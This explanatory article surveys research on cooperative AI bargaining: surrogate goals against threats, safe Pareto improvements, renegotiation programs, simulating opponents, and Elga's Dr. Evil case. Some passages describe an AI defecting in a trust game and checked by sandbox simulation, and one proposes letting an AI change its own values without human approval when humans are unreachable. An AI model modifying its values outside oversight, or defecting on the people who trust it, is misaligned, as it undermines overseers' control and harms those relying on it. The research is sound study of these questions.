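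Caspar Oesterheld proposed a way of doing this in unpublished work in 2016, according to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, a list kept by the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems. Baumann published the idea in 2017 in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* and called it a surrogate goal. His example is an agent, Alice, who may face death threats from people who want her money. She rewrites herself to care about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across as strongly as she cares about staying alive. Anyone who wants her money can now threaten to make the sphere. If she refuses and the threatener makes it, she has lost nothing she originally cared about.

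Suppose the target in the extortion example pays a bound threatener 70 per cent of the time, and making the sphere costs the threatener 1 unit, the same as carrying out the old punishment.

| Average result of one threat | Threat against the original goal | Threat against the sphere |
|---|---|---|
| Threatener's gain | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Target's loss from paying | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Target's loss from punishment, by its original goals | 3 | 0 |

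The rewritten target counts the sphere as a loss of 10, so it still pays 70 per cent of the time. Measured by its original goals, its average loss falls from 5.8 to 2.8. The surrogate helps when a threat fails, as when each side has committed itself without knowing that the other has too. It does not prevent extortion, and a target that always pays gains nothing from it.

### Getting the threatener to switch

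A surrogate goal works only if the threatener knows about it. A threatener that doesn't know will threaten the original goal, and the target will respond as it did before, so Baumann argues that adopting the surrogate has at least done no harm. But a target that has really adopted the surrogate will want to hide it, because anyone who learns about it can use it for extortion. Baumann therefore suggests announcing the change before making it, or building the surrogate into an AI system from the start.

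The new threat must also cost no more to carry out than the original. If the sphere costs 2 units to make, the threatener expects 2.2 from threatening it and 2.5 from threatening the original goal, so it goes back to the original. It also goes back if the target resists the new threat more. If the target pays only 60 per cent of the time to prevent the sphere, the threatener expects 2.

Caring too much about the sphere is also a mistake. If the target counts the sphere as a loss of 15, it may agree to demands of up to 15 rather than its previous limit of 10. Baumann concludes that a surrogate should be "threatener-neutral", leaving threats exactly as attractive as before. If a surrogate made threats less attractive, threateners might punish agents for adopting it, and they would aim that punishment at the original goals.

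Under exact neutrality, however, the threatener has no reason to prefer the sphere. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem using an example in which a rival threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the market. Bob tells his AI agent to care just as much about the rival burning $100, which would cost the rival the same and do Bob no harm. To make the rival prefer threatening to burn money, Bob could also have his agent give in slightly less often to threats against the business. In the extortion example, lowering the payment rate for the original threat from 70 to 69 per cent would be enough. But a threatener too incompetent to notice the surrogate then meets more resistance than before, and carries out the original, harmful threat more often.

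The surrogate should also rarely matter outside threats. Alice can ignore platinum spheres in daily life because they don't occur naturally. She could also care only about spheres that someone makes to carry out a threat. A threatener may still threaten both her life and the sphere to raise the stakes. Baumann proposes making the harm grow with the size of the sphere, so a threatener who wants a bigger threat can make a bigger sphere.

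Choosing a surrogate goal is more complicated when other people share the original goal. Alice's relatives also want her to live, so a death threat pressures the whole family. If each relative adopts a different surrogate, no single surrogate threat pressures them all, and the threatener may prefer the death threat again.

### Safe Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and none worse off. It is "safe" if this holds however the parties would otherwise have bargained. *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) develops a formal theory of these improvements for games that principals appoint representatives to play. Each principal trusts its representative's skill but may have no idea how it will play. By default, the principals tell the representatives to play the original game as well as they can. They could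 instead agree to restrict the representatives to certain strategies and give them different payoffs to pursue. Such an agreement is a safe Pareto improvement if it guarantees every principal at least as good a result as the default, and can give at least one a better result.

Their main example, the Demand Game, concerns a desert between two countries, Oesterheld and Conitzer's Aliceland and Bobbesia. A version with illustrative payoffs shows how the method works. Suppose each country sends soldiers or lawyers, and either demands the desert or refrains. If both send soldiers, the payoffs to Aliceland and then Bobbesia are:

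| | Bobbesia demands | Bobbesia refrains |
|---|---|---|
| Aliceland demands | −10, −10 | 4, 0 |
| Aliceland refrains | 0, 4 | 2, 2 |

If only one country sends soldiers, it gains 5 and the other loses 5. If both send lawyers, the payoffs are as in the table, except that when both make demands, each loses 1 in court instead of 10 in a war. Whatever the other country does, a country does better to send soldiers and refrain than to send lawyers, so by default both send soldiers.

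Now suppose the countries jointly tell their representatives to send only lawyers, and to treat a court case as a loss of 10. The representatives see the same payoffs as before, so they should make demands just as often. If both make demands, each country loses 1 instead of 10, and every other result is unchanged. Neither country has to know how likely a clash was.

An ordinary agreement, in which both countries refrain and take 2 each, would be harder to reach. A country that expects the other to back down thinks it will get 4, so it won't sign. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, make the same point about Chicken. They add that a country may claim to expect victory even when it doesn't, because the claim helps it bargain.

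The guarantee depends on two assumptions about the representatives. They never choose a strategy if another would do better whatever the opponent does, and they play equivalent games in equivalent ways. Two games are equivalent, or isomorphic, if relabelling the actions and rescaling each player's payoffs turns one into the other. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states the second assumption formally by requiring the outcome of one game to match the corresponding outcome of the other.

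This assumption is reasonable for a program that is given only the payoffs, but much less so for a representative that knows a court case is cheap and cares about its principal's real interests, because it will then demand the desert more often. The principals therefore have to change what the representatives want, as a surrogate goal does. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) describes this arrangement, in which the principals judge results by the original game and the representatives act on other payoffs.

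Not every game has an improvement of this kind, and Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that finding one is NP-complete under some assumptions, so no known method stays fast as games grow. Sauerberg and Oesterheld allowed side payments and tested their methods on 50,000 random games of each size from three to nine actions per player. With payments, they found many more improvements, and larger ones, but payments also tended to make it harder for the players to agree on one.

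They also found a way to avoid the crash by using an outside investor. In their version of Chicken, each driver gets −9 if neither swerves and 3 if both do. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. The drivers write "dare" or "swerve" on slips of paper and then both swerve, whatever they wrote. They then pay each other so that each ends with the payoff the slips would have produced in the real game. If both wrote "dare", each must end at −9, and the 24 units left over go to an investor who bought the right to them in advance. In the equilibrium where the drivers randomise, both write "dare" one time in 36, so the right is worth two-thirds of a unit. The drivers split that price and choose what to write as they would have chosen whether to swerve in the real game.

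### Whether each agent would agree

A safe Pareto improvement is better than the default, but an agent may have better options. Aliceland might prefer to commit to demanding the desert and make sure that Bobbesia finds out first. Oesterheld has called this a gap in the justification for such schemes.

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) looked for conditions under which each agent would independently choose a safe Pareto improvement. Their agents submit programs that can read each other's code. In one example, two AI assistants try to arrange a meeting between their principals in one of three slots. The first slot is worth 3 to one principal and 1 to the other, the second reverses these values, and the third is worth 1 to both. If there is no meeting, both get 0. Each assistant expects the other to yield and insists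 on its own principal's favourite slot, so they fail to arrange a meeting.

They propose adding a renegotiation routine to each program. The routine works out what would happen if both programs followed their usual strategies. If the result is wasteful and both routines propose the same improvement, such as the third slot, the programs adopt it. Otherwise they follow their usual strategies. An agent loses nothing by adding the routine if it is certain that no opponent will treat it worse for having done so.

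The assistants may still disagree about which improvement to propose, since the first and second slots are also better than no meeting. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program offer a set of acceptable fallbacks, which can depend on the other program, and pick a result from the overlap. They prove that if, as they further assume, opponents won't punish certain additions to this set, agents will be willing to guarantee everyone a minimum payoff. This minimum is the least an agent would get in any efficient outcome, meaning one where no agent can do better without another doing worse. In the assistants' case, the minimum is 1 for each.

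In the extortion example, the efficient outcomes are those in which the target either pays or refuses and is not punished. Across these outcomes, the lowest payoff is therefore 0 for the threatener and −4 for the target, compared with −1 and −10 if both take a hard line. In one suitable fallback, the target would destroy 4 units of its own property and the threatener would leave it alone. Neither side would then do better than if it had conceded, so the fallback does not reward either side for having taken a hard line.

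It does make stubbornness less risky, however. Suppose targets refuse 90 per cent of the time. A threatener that loses 1 by punishing expects to lose 0.5 by binding itself, so it makes no threat. With the fallback, it loses nothing after a refusal and expects to gain 0.4, so it has a reason to threaten.

In its research agenda of April 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk considers two rules to prevent this. Under "participation independence", an agent makes the same demands it would have made if the other side had refused to take part in the scheme. Under "foreknowledge independence", it makes the same demands it would have made if it had known in advance that the other side would refuse. An agent that demands 60 per cent of a resource from everyone, whether or not they take part, satisfies the first rule. It breaks the second if it would have demanded 50 per cent had it known that the other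 side would refuse. The Center hasn't settled whether the stricter rule is necessary.

The agenda also questions the assumptions about punishment, since agents might not study each other's programs closely and might simply bargain harder against anyone known to use renegotiation. The published algorithm offers its fallback even to agents that have become more aggressive, which invites exploitation. The Center thinks that making the offer conditional would solve this, but has not yet confirmed it formally.

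### Simulated conflict

Renegotiation can also replace a real war with a simulated one. The parties bargain as they otherwise would, but if they fail to agree, they honour the result of the simulation. DiGiovanni and colleagues describe a simple version, a lottery that gives one side a disputed territory with a probability equal to its chance of winning the war.

Suppose the territory is worth 10 units, the stronger side would win a war 60 per cent of the time, and each side would lose 3 units by fighting. War would leave the stronger side with 3 units on average and the weaker with 1, while the lottery would give them 6 and 4. Both sides avoid the losses from fighting without having to agree on a fair division, and the stronger side keeps its advantage. The Center on Long-Term Risk mentions single combat between champions as a historical precedent.

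Both sides must trust the simulation, and the loser must be unable to start a real war afterwards. Both sides may also have to reveal military secrets to make the simulation accurate. If the stronger side believes it has a 95 per cent chance of winning a real war, it expects 6.5 units from fighting and will reject a lottery that gives it only 6.

Simulated conflict is less suited to plain extortion, because punishing the target in the extortion example doesn't settle a dispute the way a war over territory does. If the threatener only simulated the punishment, an ordinary target would lose nothing by refusing. It would therefore never pay, so the threatener would insist on real punishment. A surrogate goal avoids this problem because the target still wants to prevent the harmless punishment.

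### How agents could lose the option

The Center on Long-Term Risk expects capable AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that early systems or their developers will rule them out by mistake. For example, a developer might forbid its AI from changing its own values without human approval. If a war killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't consult humans. The developer would then have to make sure the AI could not pass off some other change of values as a surrogate goal.

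A surrogate goal can also fail if the agent adopts it too late. Suppose the target plans to start caring about the sphere next week but fixes its policy on threats today. It doesn't care about spheres yet, so it has no reason to give in to threats to make one, and it commits to refusing them. The threatener can foresee this and will keep threatening the original goal. The target should therefore adopt the surrogate before it makes other bargaining commitments, which is difficult if it is also racing to commit first.

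The agenda includes tests of whether current AI models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives. It also includes further theory, a written case addressed to AI developers, and preparations for handing some of the research to AI assistants. So far, the Center has found that models are mostly poor at reasoning about these ideas, even when given plenty of background material.

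Building a surrogate goal into an agent seems easier. Oesterheld and colleagues got agents based on older language models to respond to threats to burn money much as they responded to ordinary threats. They tested only the target's side, so their results do not show that a threatener would threaten the surrogate instead.

### Suspicious threateners and cheaper threats

A threatener might ignore the surrogate goal because it suspects a trick. If the target only pretends to care about the sphere, it will refuse every demand backed by a threat to make one, and the threatener will waste resources carrying out the threat. When making the sphere takes the same resources as the original punishment, even a slight suspicion will keep the threatener targeting the original goal.

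The Center on Long-Term Risk proposes compensating the threatener for this risk. The target picks a surrogate threat that would hurt the threatener less to carry out than the original, and gives in to both equally often. This offsets only a small risk. When the target gives in 70 per cent of the time and the threatener would lose half a unit by carrying out the surrogate threat, that threat is still worth making as long as the threatener thinks the chance of a trick is below about 5 per cent. Even if the threatener would lose nothing, the limit would be about 11 per cent. The target therefore also needs good proof that its new goal is real.

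A target also receives more threats if the threatener loses less by carrying out the surrogate threat. If the threatener loses half a unit instead of 1 by making the sphere, the refusal rate needed to deter threats rises from 80 to 89 per cent. A target that refuses 85 per cent of demands, and so received no threats before, would now receive them and lose an average of 0.6 units to each. People who would never threaten murder may also be willing to threaten to make a sphere, which is legal.

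Matching the costs more closely would help, but the target may not know them. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, models threateners who privately know what each threat would cost them, for example in reputation. *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* lists this private information among the main obstacles. If a threat against the sphere costs some threateners 0.5 units and others 2, the first group will switch to it and may threaten more often, while the second will keep threatening the original goal.

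Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought of a similar scheme independently, objected that the rewritten agent would want to change its goals again. Alice now cares about the sphere, so she has a reason to protect it with a second surrogate, or to stop caring about it so that nobody can use it against her. Baumann replied that she could also give herself a strong wish to keep her new goals, though this might prevent her from making other changes she later had good reason to make. An updateless agent could avoid the problem by keeping its original goals and treating threats against the sphere as serious because that is the best policy.

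Whether the surrogate is worth the extra threats depends on how often threats fail and how much harm they do. A target that pays 70 per cent of the time benefits unless the number of threats more than doubles. If it pays 90 per cent of the time, an increase of about 28 per cent cancels the benefit. But if the original punishment would do 1,000 units of harm instead of 10, and the target still pays 90 per cent of the time, threats would have to become almost 29 times as common to cancel the benefit.

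## Simulating the other player before acting

Refusal policies, rewritten goals and surrogate goals protect a target only if the threatener finds out about them in time. If the target is a program, the threatener can find out by running a copy of it, confronting the copy with the planned threat and watching what it does. The target can do the same to the threatener. For now, we assume that a copy either doesn't know it is a copy or can't act on that knowledge.

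### Whoever simulates moves second

In the extortion example, the threatener demands 4 units and can make the target lose 10 by losing 1 itself. Suppose it simulates the target before deciding whether to commit to carrying out the threat. If the simulated target refuses even when the threatener is committed, committing would lose the threatener 1, so it doesn't commit. If the simulated target pays, the threatener commits and collects the 4 units. A target that simulates the threatener adapts in the same way.

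| Who simulates | What the copy does | What the simulator does next | Threatener | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threatener | Refuses a bound threat | Makes no threat | 0 | 0 |
| Threatener | Pays | Binds itself and collects | +4 | −4 |
| Target | Binds itself to punish | Pays | +4 | −4 |
| Target | Would let a refusal pass | Refuses | 0 | 0 |

An agent that simulates its opponent before acting adapts to a choice that is already fixed, which makes the opponent the first mover. The simulator is therefore in the weaker position, even though it knows more. An agent that expects to be simulated can pick the behaviour it wants others to adapt to. If it is the target of a threat, it does best to refuse to give in, and if it is the threatener, it does best to commit itself to carrying out the threat.

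In many games, simulating the opponent helps. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Without prediction, each player can guarantee winning half the time on average, but a player who can simulate the opponent wins every round. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* proves that in any zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the option to simulate never hurts the simulator and never helps the simulated player. Threat games differ because carrying out the threat hurts both sides, so a target can exploit the threatener's wish to avoid that loss.

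### What simulation costs and who gains from it

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* models games in which one player can give up a fixed amount of its payoff to learn exactly what the other will do, and then makes its best reply. The main example is a trust game. Alice has $100,000 and could let an AI made by a company called Bobble invest it. If the AI cooperates, it earns $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split. If it defects, Bobble takes the whole $150,000. Without simulation, Alice expects the AI to defect and keeps her money in the bank. For $7,000, she can hire a programmer to run the AI in a sandbox.

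Alice simulates only some of the time. If she always simulated, Bobble would always cooperate, and she could save $7,000 by trusting it blindly. But if she always trusted it blindly, Bobble would defect. In the equilibrium between these extremes, Alice simulates five times in six and trusts blindly otherwise, while Bobble defects 7 per cent of the time. At that rate, the losses that simulation would prevent average $7,000, the same as the cost of simulating. Bobble gets $25,000 if it cooperates and a one-in-six chance of $150,000 if it defects, which is worth the same on average. Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble $25,000, whereas both would gain nothing without the option to simulate. There is still a bad equilibrium in which Bobble nearly always defects and Alice walks away without simulating.

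Alice doesn't simulate more when simulation is cheaper. At a price of $1,000, she would still simulate Bobble five times in six, because only that rate leaves Bobble indifferent between cooperating and defecting. But Bobble, the AI, would defect only 1 per cent of the time, so Alice gets both the saving and the extra safety. Above $20,000, simulation isn't worth its cost.

Suppose the model is applied to extortion, and the threatener can either commit to its threat at once or first pay 0.1 units to simulate the target. It is still an equilibrium for the threatener to commit without simulating and the target to pay, or for the target to refuse and the threatener to leave it alone. There is also a new equilibrium, in which the threatener simulates 60 per cent of the time and otherwise commits without simulating, and the target refuses 10 per cent of the time. Oddly, the threatener then expects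 3.5 units, less than the 4 it gets in the equilibrium where it never simulates and the target always pays.

If simulation uses no resources, simulating the target before committing to a threat is never worse for the threatener than committing without doing so, and it is better whenever the target would refuse. A threatener with any doubt about whether the target will give in will therefore simulate it first. But a target that expects this will refuse, and the threatener gets nothing. If someone paid the threatener to simulate, this outcome would be the only equilibrium left. A threatener may therefore want to make itself provably unable to simulate.

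*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* lists the threat game among those where the effect of simulation depends on which equilibrium the players would otherwise have reached. It also gives a game in which being able to simulate makes the simulator worse off. Without simulation, the other player has one move that is always best for it, and the simulator gets 2 by replying to that move. When the simulator can simulate the other player, the other player does better to switch to a second move, because the simulator's best reply to it gives the other player a higher payoff. The simulator then gets 1, even though simulation is optional and free.

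Simulation can also hurt both players. In another of the paper's examples, one founder invites another to start a company that would be worth 100 to each. The second founder would keep her profit behind a four-letter password. The first could double his payoff by guessing it, but there are 456,976 possibilities and a wrong guess means prison, so he wouldn't try. If he can easily simulate her to learn the password, she foresees the theft and turns down the invitation.

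The model's assumption that the simulator always makes its best reply excludes an important case for threats, the updateless threatener. This threatener simulates the target, sees that it will refuse, and commits to the threat anyway, because it wants targets to foresee that refusing won't help. Simulation then no longer settles who moves first. The paper acknowledges that excluding such behaviour limits its results.

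### Players who can randomise

A simulated copy may not make the same random choices as the original. In their follow-up, Kovařík and colleagues studied simulated players with randomness that nobody else can predict, so the simulator learns only the probability of each action. A rock-paper-scissors robot that plays each move a third of the time loses every round to an opponent that can predict its moves, but it breaks even on average against one that learns only the probabilities.

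This change removes the benefit of simulation in the simplest trust game. In their version, with payoffs in thousands of dollars, Alice gains 20 if she trusts Bob's robot and it cooperates, and loses 100 if it defects. Bob gains 20 or 100 respectively. A simulation costs Alice 2. Bob can now send a robot that cooperates 99 per cent of the time, and Alice will still trust it after seeing that figure. He can lower the figure to about 83 per cent, where she only just breaks even by trusting the robot. She has already paid for the simulation by then, so Bob has no reason to leave her enough to recover its cost. Alice foresees this, so she neither simulates the robot nor trusts it. Kovařík and colleagues proved more generally that this kind of simulation creates no equilibrium better for both sides if the simulated player sees the simulator's move before acting.

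Simulation becomes useful again if Alice can trust the robot partially and the robot can't tell partial trust from full trust. Suppose that under partial trust, Alice and Bob each gain 10 when the robot cooperates, while Alice loses 25 and Bob gains 25 when it defects. If Bob's robot cooperates less than about 88 per cent of the time, Alice will switch from full to partial trust, and his average payoff will fall from 29 to 12. He therefore has it cooperate about 88 per cent of the time. Both players make a profit in the resulting equilibrium, where Bob sends this robot 92 per cent of the time and one that always defects 8 per cent of the time, while Alice sometimes simulates and sometimes gives partial trust without simulating.

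The target of a threat can refuse less often if it randomizes unpredictably. In the extortion example, refusing 80 per cent of bound threats is enough to remove the threatener's profit, as long as the threatener can't foresee the draw. A threatener that can foresee it will bind itself only when the target is going to pay, and the target will lose 0.8 units on average, so a target whose draws are predictable has to refuse every time. The founder with the password also benefits from unpredictable randomness, because a thief can't use a simulation that reveals only "four random letters".

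### Two programs that run each other

If both players simulate each other, the first program runs the second, which runs the first, and so on without end. Oesterheld stopped this regress in the prisoner's dilemma by having the program occasionally act without simulating the other player.

```
GroundedFairBot(opponent):
    with probability ε:
        cooperate
    otherwise:
        run opponent(GroundedFairBot)
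        and take the same action
```

Here ε is a small number such as 0.05. When two of these programs meet, each run starts another with probability 0.95, so the chain contains 19 nested runs on average and eventually ends. The innermost program cooperates without simulating its opponent. The program that ran it copies that move, and so does each program above, up to the real player, so both players always cooperate.

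Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. A program that always defects against this one meets cooperation only 5 per cent of the time and averages 1.2. No program can get more than 3 against it if ε is at most a third, so two copies form an equilibrium. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move.

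A program that simulates its opponent responds to what the opponent does, so a renamed variable doesn't affect it as it would a program that compares source code. Other programs cooperate only if they can prove that the opponent will, which may be impossible if the opponent is a large neural network. Simulation requires only the ability to run the opponent. Programs that rely on proof and programs that rely on simulation will still cooperate with each other.

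The program cooperates with an opponent that always cooperates, even though it could exploit that opponent without risk. AXRP's *49* (2026), a podcast interview with Oesterheld, discusses how to avoid this. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* writes the program in a few lines of Python and notes as a drawback that it can take a long time to run. A smaller ε increases the running time, and at ε = 0.01 the average chain has 99 nested runs.

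Ending the regress does not settle who gives way in a threat game either. Suppose the threatener's program binds itself blindly with probability 0.01, and otherwise runs the target's program and binds itself if the target pays. The target's program refuses blindly with probability 0.01, and otherwise runs the threatener's program and pays if the threatener is bound. Each chain of simulations ends when a program acts blindly. If that program is the threatener's, every threatener above it in the chain binds itself and every target pays. If it is the target's, no threatener above it binds itself and no target pays. The two cases are about equally likely. But the real threatener and the real target each start their own chain, and the two chains can end differently. About a quarter of the time, the threatener binds itself while the target refuses, and the punishment follows even though each program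 made its best reply to the result of its simulation.

### What simulating programs can achieve

Oesterheld's program can react only to its opponent's most recent simulated move, and it can't simulate several opponents. In a three-player game, a program that simulated both opponents would start almost two new simulations, on average, for each earlier one, and with ε at 0.1 the process would end only one time in nine. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) removed both limits by changing the order of the program's steps.

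Their program starts with a list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Its time step is the count of numbers before the first one below ε. At step 0 it acts immediately. At any later step it runs every player's program, including its own, on shortened copies of the list, which places those programs at earlier steps. It then chooses an action based on the whole simulated history. The process ends because the step number always falls. A program also has no information about how many steps come after its own.

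If all the programs share one list, they can sustain nearly every outcome that programs comparing source code can. Any feasible outcome is an equilibrium if it gives each player more than the others could force it down to. If each program has its own list, the same result still holds for games in which each player's action changes every player's payoff by a fixed amount, whatever the others do.

The extortion example is such a game. The payment moves 4 units whether or not the threatener punishes, and the punishment does the same damage whether or not the target pays. Programs that only run each other can therefore sustain extortion. The threatener's program punishes unless the target has paid at every earlier step. If the target's program starts refusing a small fraction of the time, it saves 4 units each time it refuses but loses 10 almost as often. Rewording the target's code makes no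 difference, because the threatener's program responds only to what the target does. A program that compared the text of the code instead would punish a paying target whose code was worded differently.

In other games, separate random lists cause problems because a deviation and its punishment no longer coincide. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with three pirates dividing 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. The first pirate can defect and get 14, leaving nothing for those who cooperate. Any two pirates can prevent this by both hiring a lawyer, who enforces a split of 9 each. Suppose the first pirate's program defects three-quarters of the time. Each of the others detects this, and hires the lawyer, at most three-quarters of the time. Because they do so independently, both hire him only nine times in sixteen. The first pirate then averages 10.75, more than the 10 he would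 get by cooperating. If the others punish him by defecting instead, he still averages about 10.66.

The pirates could cooperate by comparing source code. Cooper and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition on when programs halt, the pirates' programs cannot cooperate without shared randomness if they use one another only by running them. They leave open exactly which outcomes such programs can reach.

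A simulator may also need more than one sample. In another of their examples, the first player has $3 and can keep it or send it to the second player, which doubles it to $6. The second player can then be greedy and keep everything, or be fair and return $4. If the first player runs the second's program once and sends the money only if that run is fair, the second can profit by being greedy a quarter of the time. It receives the money three times in four and keeps an average of $3 when it does, so it averages $2.25 overall, compared with $2 if it were always fair. If the first player requires two fair runs, the second can't profit by being greedy at any rate. A single run can be just as uninformative for a threatener testing a target that might pay, or for a target testing a threatener that might be bluffing.

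### Simulating the whole game together

Two players who run separate simulations may see different results. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a device that shows both players the same simulation. It takes both players' code, simulates their interaction, and shows them the result before they act.

A single simulation wouldn't produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. After watching it, the agents would know that they were the real ones and that nobody would respond to what they did next, so both would defect. The device therefore gives the simulated agents a device of their own, and this repeats at each level. Each time, there is a small chance, say 1 per cent, that the device doesn't run a simulation. An agent can now see how many levels of simulation are below it, but not whether agents at a level above are watching it.

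The resulting game is strategically equivalent to playing the original game repeatedly, with a 99 per cent chance of another round each time. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round, because its agents act first, and reality corresponds to the last. Only reality affects the payoffs, whereas in an ordinary repeated game every round counts in proportion to the chance that the players reach it. If *p* is the chance of another round, the round after *k* earlier ones has weight *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*), which is also the probability that exactly *k* simulations lie below reality. Any pair of strategies therefore has the same expected payoffs in both games.

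With the payoffs above, suppose both agents cooperate until they see a defection and then defect for good. An agent that defects has a 1 per cent chance of being real, in which case it gets 5. If it is simulated, it starts a series of defections that reaches the real agents and leaves them with 1 each. Defecting therefore yields an average of 1.04, compared with 3 for cooperating.

The equivalence also carries over the bad equilibria of repeated games. One agent could demand that the other let itself be cheated whenever the number of simulations below the current one is divisible by ten, and defect permanently after any resistance. Kovarik and colleagues expect agents to submit to such a device only if all of them gain from it. That expectation is reasonable when staying out leaves an agent no worse off than before, but an extortionist could threaten to punish a target for staying out.

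### When the better predictor does worse

The Alignment Forum post *Example decision theory problem* describes the clearest case of the simulator's weak position, a problem called Agent Simulates Predictor. It is a version of Newcomb's problem, the choice between taking one box and taking two, in which the agent has far more computing power than the predictor. The agent can run the predictor in full, while the predictor can't run the agent and relies on a general understanding of how the agent decides.

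Suppose the agent simulates the predictor before choosing. It now knows what the predictor concluded, so it treats the contents of the closed box as settled and takes both boxes to gain the extra $1,000. The predictor can foresee this without a simulation, because it knows that the agent will simulate it and treat the answer as a fact. It leaves the closed box empty, and the agent gets $1,000. An agent too weak to simulate the predictor, and known to take one box, would get $1 million.

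The same thing can happen with threats. Suppose a simple threatener can't simulate a sophisticated target, but knows that the target simulates everyone it meets and then makes the best reply to what it finds. The threatener commits itself to carrying out its threat if the target refuses. The target learns of this commitment through simulation and pays. A target that could not simulate the threatener, and was known to refuse demands, would have kept its 4 units.

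In these cases, the order in which the agents act can differ from their order in reasoning. The agent that takes the other's conclusion as given and adapts to it comes second in reasoning, and the other agent is the first mover in the threat game. A threatener that simulates the target on Sunday and binds itself on Monday acts before the target does but comes second in reasoning. If the target instead simulates the threatener on Sunday, learns that it will bind itself on Monday, and sends the money early, the target acts first but still comes second in reasoning.

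An agent with more computing power is tempted to move second, but it doesn't have to. LessWrong's topic page *Agent Simulates Predictor* lists years of discussion, including a post on whether the problem is fair. The agent loses the million because of how it uses the prediction, not simply because it is intelligent, since it could run the predictor and still take one box. To do this reliably, it has to settle its policy before it works out what the predictor concluded, which means deciding when to stop thinking. A target could likewise commit to refusing before it simulates the threatener. This deters the threatener only if it knows that the target won't act on what the simulation shows. A weak threatener that has heard only that the target is a powerful simulator will still commit to its threat, and the target will refuse.

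Agents that can't simulate each other at all have to predict each other by reasoning alone. *Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings* (Chan, 2025) considers such interactions, in which agents influence each other without communication or any other causal contact. A commenter took the work to show that language models have superrational propensities, meaning that they tend to cooperate because they expect similar agents to reach the same decision. The commenter added that successful cooperation between different models would also require other abilities, possibly quite advanced ones. Similarity helps less in a threat game than in the prisoner's dilemma because the players face different choices. The threatener chooses whether to bind itself and the target chooses whether to pay, so even two copies of the same program can't decide what to do by assuming that both will do the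 same thing.

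## Deterring an agent that may be in a simulation

If a copy of an agent can't tell that it is a copy, the original can't be sure that it isn't one. A simulator can then influence the original by announcing how it will treat copies, even if the original is out of its reach.

### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

Elga (2004) gives the standard example in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*. Dr. Evil is in an impregnable battlestation on the moon, about to launch a bomb that will destroy the Earth. The Philosophy Defense Force, which he knows never sends false or misleading messages, tells him by letter that it has made a duplicate of him, called Dup, in a replica of the battlestation. Dup has exactly the same experiences as Dr. Evil, including reading the same letter. The force will treat Dup well if he surrenders within ten minutes and torture him if he doesn't.

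The force has no power over Dr. Evil, but the reader of the letter may be Dup. Elga argues that the reader should consider himself equally likely to be Dr. Evil or Dup, and should surrender because his plans aren't worth the risk of torture.

The argument relies on a principle of indifference, under which an agent should give equal probability to any two situations that belong to the same possible world and feel exactly alike. Elga limits the principle to a single world because otherwise everyone would have to think it as likely as not that they were a brain in a vat. The principle therefore applies only to someone who already believes that the world contains another person with exactly his experiences, as Dr. Evil does after reading the letter.

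Elga defends equal probabilities with the case of Al, whom researchers duplicate overnight. They also toss a coin with a 10 per cent chance of landing heads. In the first version, Al and his duplicate both wake up whatever the coin shows. The coin has nothing to do with the duplication, so a man who woke and learned that he was Al should still give heads a probability of 10 per cent. In the second version, Al wakes if the coin lands heads, the duplicate wakes if it lands tails, and whoever doesn't wake stays in a coma. Elga holds that the man who wakes should again give heads 10 per cent, because someone was going to wake with these experiences either way and so he has learned nothing about the coin.

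Together, these two claims settle the first version. "Tails, and I am Al" and "tails, and I am the duplicate" are each nine times as likely as "heads, and I am Al", so they must be equally likely.

The argument depends mostly on the coma version, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. Suppose a man in the first version would be 80 per cent confident of being Al. For him, waking in the coma version is evidence of heads and raises its probability from 10 to about 31 per cent. The probability stays at 10 per cent only for someone who already divides his confidence equally between being Al and being the duplicate. Elga replies that Al can't use his memories of being Al as evidence, since the duplicate would have the same memories.

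Surrender also depends on what Dr. Evil wants. He surrenders because he fears torture, whichever of the two he is. If he cared only about destroying the Earth, he would launch the bomb, because Dup's controls aren't connected to anything, so his choice affects the Earth only if he is the real Dr. Evil.

Elga was "not entirely comfortable" with his conclusion. Dr. Evil could have protected himself by filling his battlestation with brains in vats, each with his experiences and each facing torture if it surrendered. With one Dup and 100 such brains, the reader of the letter would have a 100 in 102 chance of being tortured for surrendering and a 1 in 102 chance for refusing. The force could respond with thousands of brains of its own, and Dr. Evil with millions. Elga disliked the thought that the fate of the Earth should depend on this "brain race".

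### Does the doubt come with a number?

In *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, Weatherson (2005) accepts that Dr. Evil has no more reason to believe he is Dr. Evil than to believe he is Dup, but denies that this makes the probability of each exactly one half. He distinguishes risk from uncertainty. A roulette player faces risk, because she has good reason to give each slot the same precise probability. Whether there will be a nuclear attack on an American city this century is uncertain, because nobody has comparable grounds for a precise probability. Weatherson treats doubts about one's own identity as uncertainty, so Dr. Evil might reasonably have a range of probabilities for being Dup, say from 20 to 80 per cent, and the same range for being Dr. Evil.

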